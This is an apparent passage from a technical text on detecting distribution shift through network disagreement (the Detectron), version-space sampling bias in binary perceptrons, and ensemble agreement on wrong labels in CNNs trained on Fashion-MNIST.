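Ginsberg and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the Detectron for too long. The disagreement rate approached 100% on both shifted and ordinary photographs, which made the test useless. But the rate rose at different speeds on the two kinds of photograph, and the gap between them was largest after about 50 training batches. With 100 photographs in each set, ten batches were enough to tell them apart almost perfectly. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when disagreement on ordinary data reaches about 50%.

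The useful measurement is how hard it is to find a network that disagrees on x, such as the number of training steps, the extra loss on the training data or the growth in the weights. This measurement needs a baseline. If reversing the label of x takes 40 steps, we need to know how many steps it takes to reverse the labels of ordinary inputs that the network classifies correctly. The Detectron gets its baseline from the 100 batches of ordinary data.

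A penalty measured by search is only an upper limit on the lowest possible penalty, because another starting point or optimiser might find a disagreeing network with a smaller one. For the kernel class and sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU networks, the convex programs described earlier give the exact minimum when the penalty is measured by the norm.

### Why the networks found may be unrepresentative

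Training many networks and counting how many give x each label can produce shares far from those in the version space. One example is the *binary perceptron*, a single threshold unit whose weights must each be 1 or −1.

Suppose a network has three weights, each 1 or −1, and no constant, and the training examples are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), both labelled +. Only two of the eight possible weight settings fit, (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). They disagree on the new input (1, 1, −1), where their weighted sums are 3 and −1. But changing any one weight of either setting breaks the fit, so a search that starts from one, changes one weight at a time and always keeps fitting the data will never reach the other.

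With many weights and random examples, calculations from statistical physics indicate that typical solutions are isolated in a similar way. We would have to change a fixed fraction of all the weights to get from one solution to the nearest other. Mathematicians proved this in 2021 for a symmetric version, in which the unit fires when the absolute value of its weighted sum is below a limit. Typical solutions therefore look hard to find, but simple algorithms do find solutions when there are few examples per weight. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly explained this by proving that a rare, well-connected cluster of solutions also exists in that case, and that an efficient algorithm can find solutions in it.

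If two solutions from that cluster disagree on x, then solutions that fit the training data can disagree on x. But the share of solutions in the cluster that label x positive may be very different from the share among all solutions, and a label that many isolated solutions give x might never appear in the sample. The binary perceptron shows that this problem can occur, though large networks with real-valued weights may behave differently.

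An ensemble of ordinary image classifiers shows a related bias. Liu, Chiotellis and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained 20 networks from scratch on the same small set of labelled images. On each of the four data sets they tried, the networks all agreed on the wrong answer for some inputs. They conclude that the part of the version space that training reaches is biased. This part moves towards the correct labelling as the training set grows, but probably doesn't contain that labelling for most of that time.

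In their Fashion-MNIST experiments, networks trained on 1,000 randomly chosen images had an error of 16.1% on new images, but two networks disagreed on only 7.55% of those images on average. When one network is wrong, the other either disagrees with it or gives the same wrong answer, so the two must share a wrong answer on at least 8.5% of the new images. If a network of the same architecture fitted the 1,000 training images and also the correct labels for those new images, it would disagree with both networks on all of them. Those images would then lie in the disagreement region, even though two separately trained networks gave each of them the same label.
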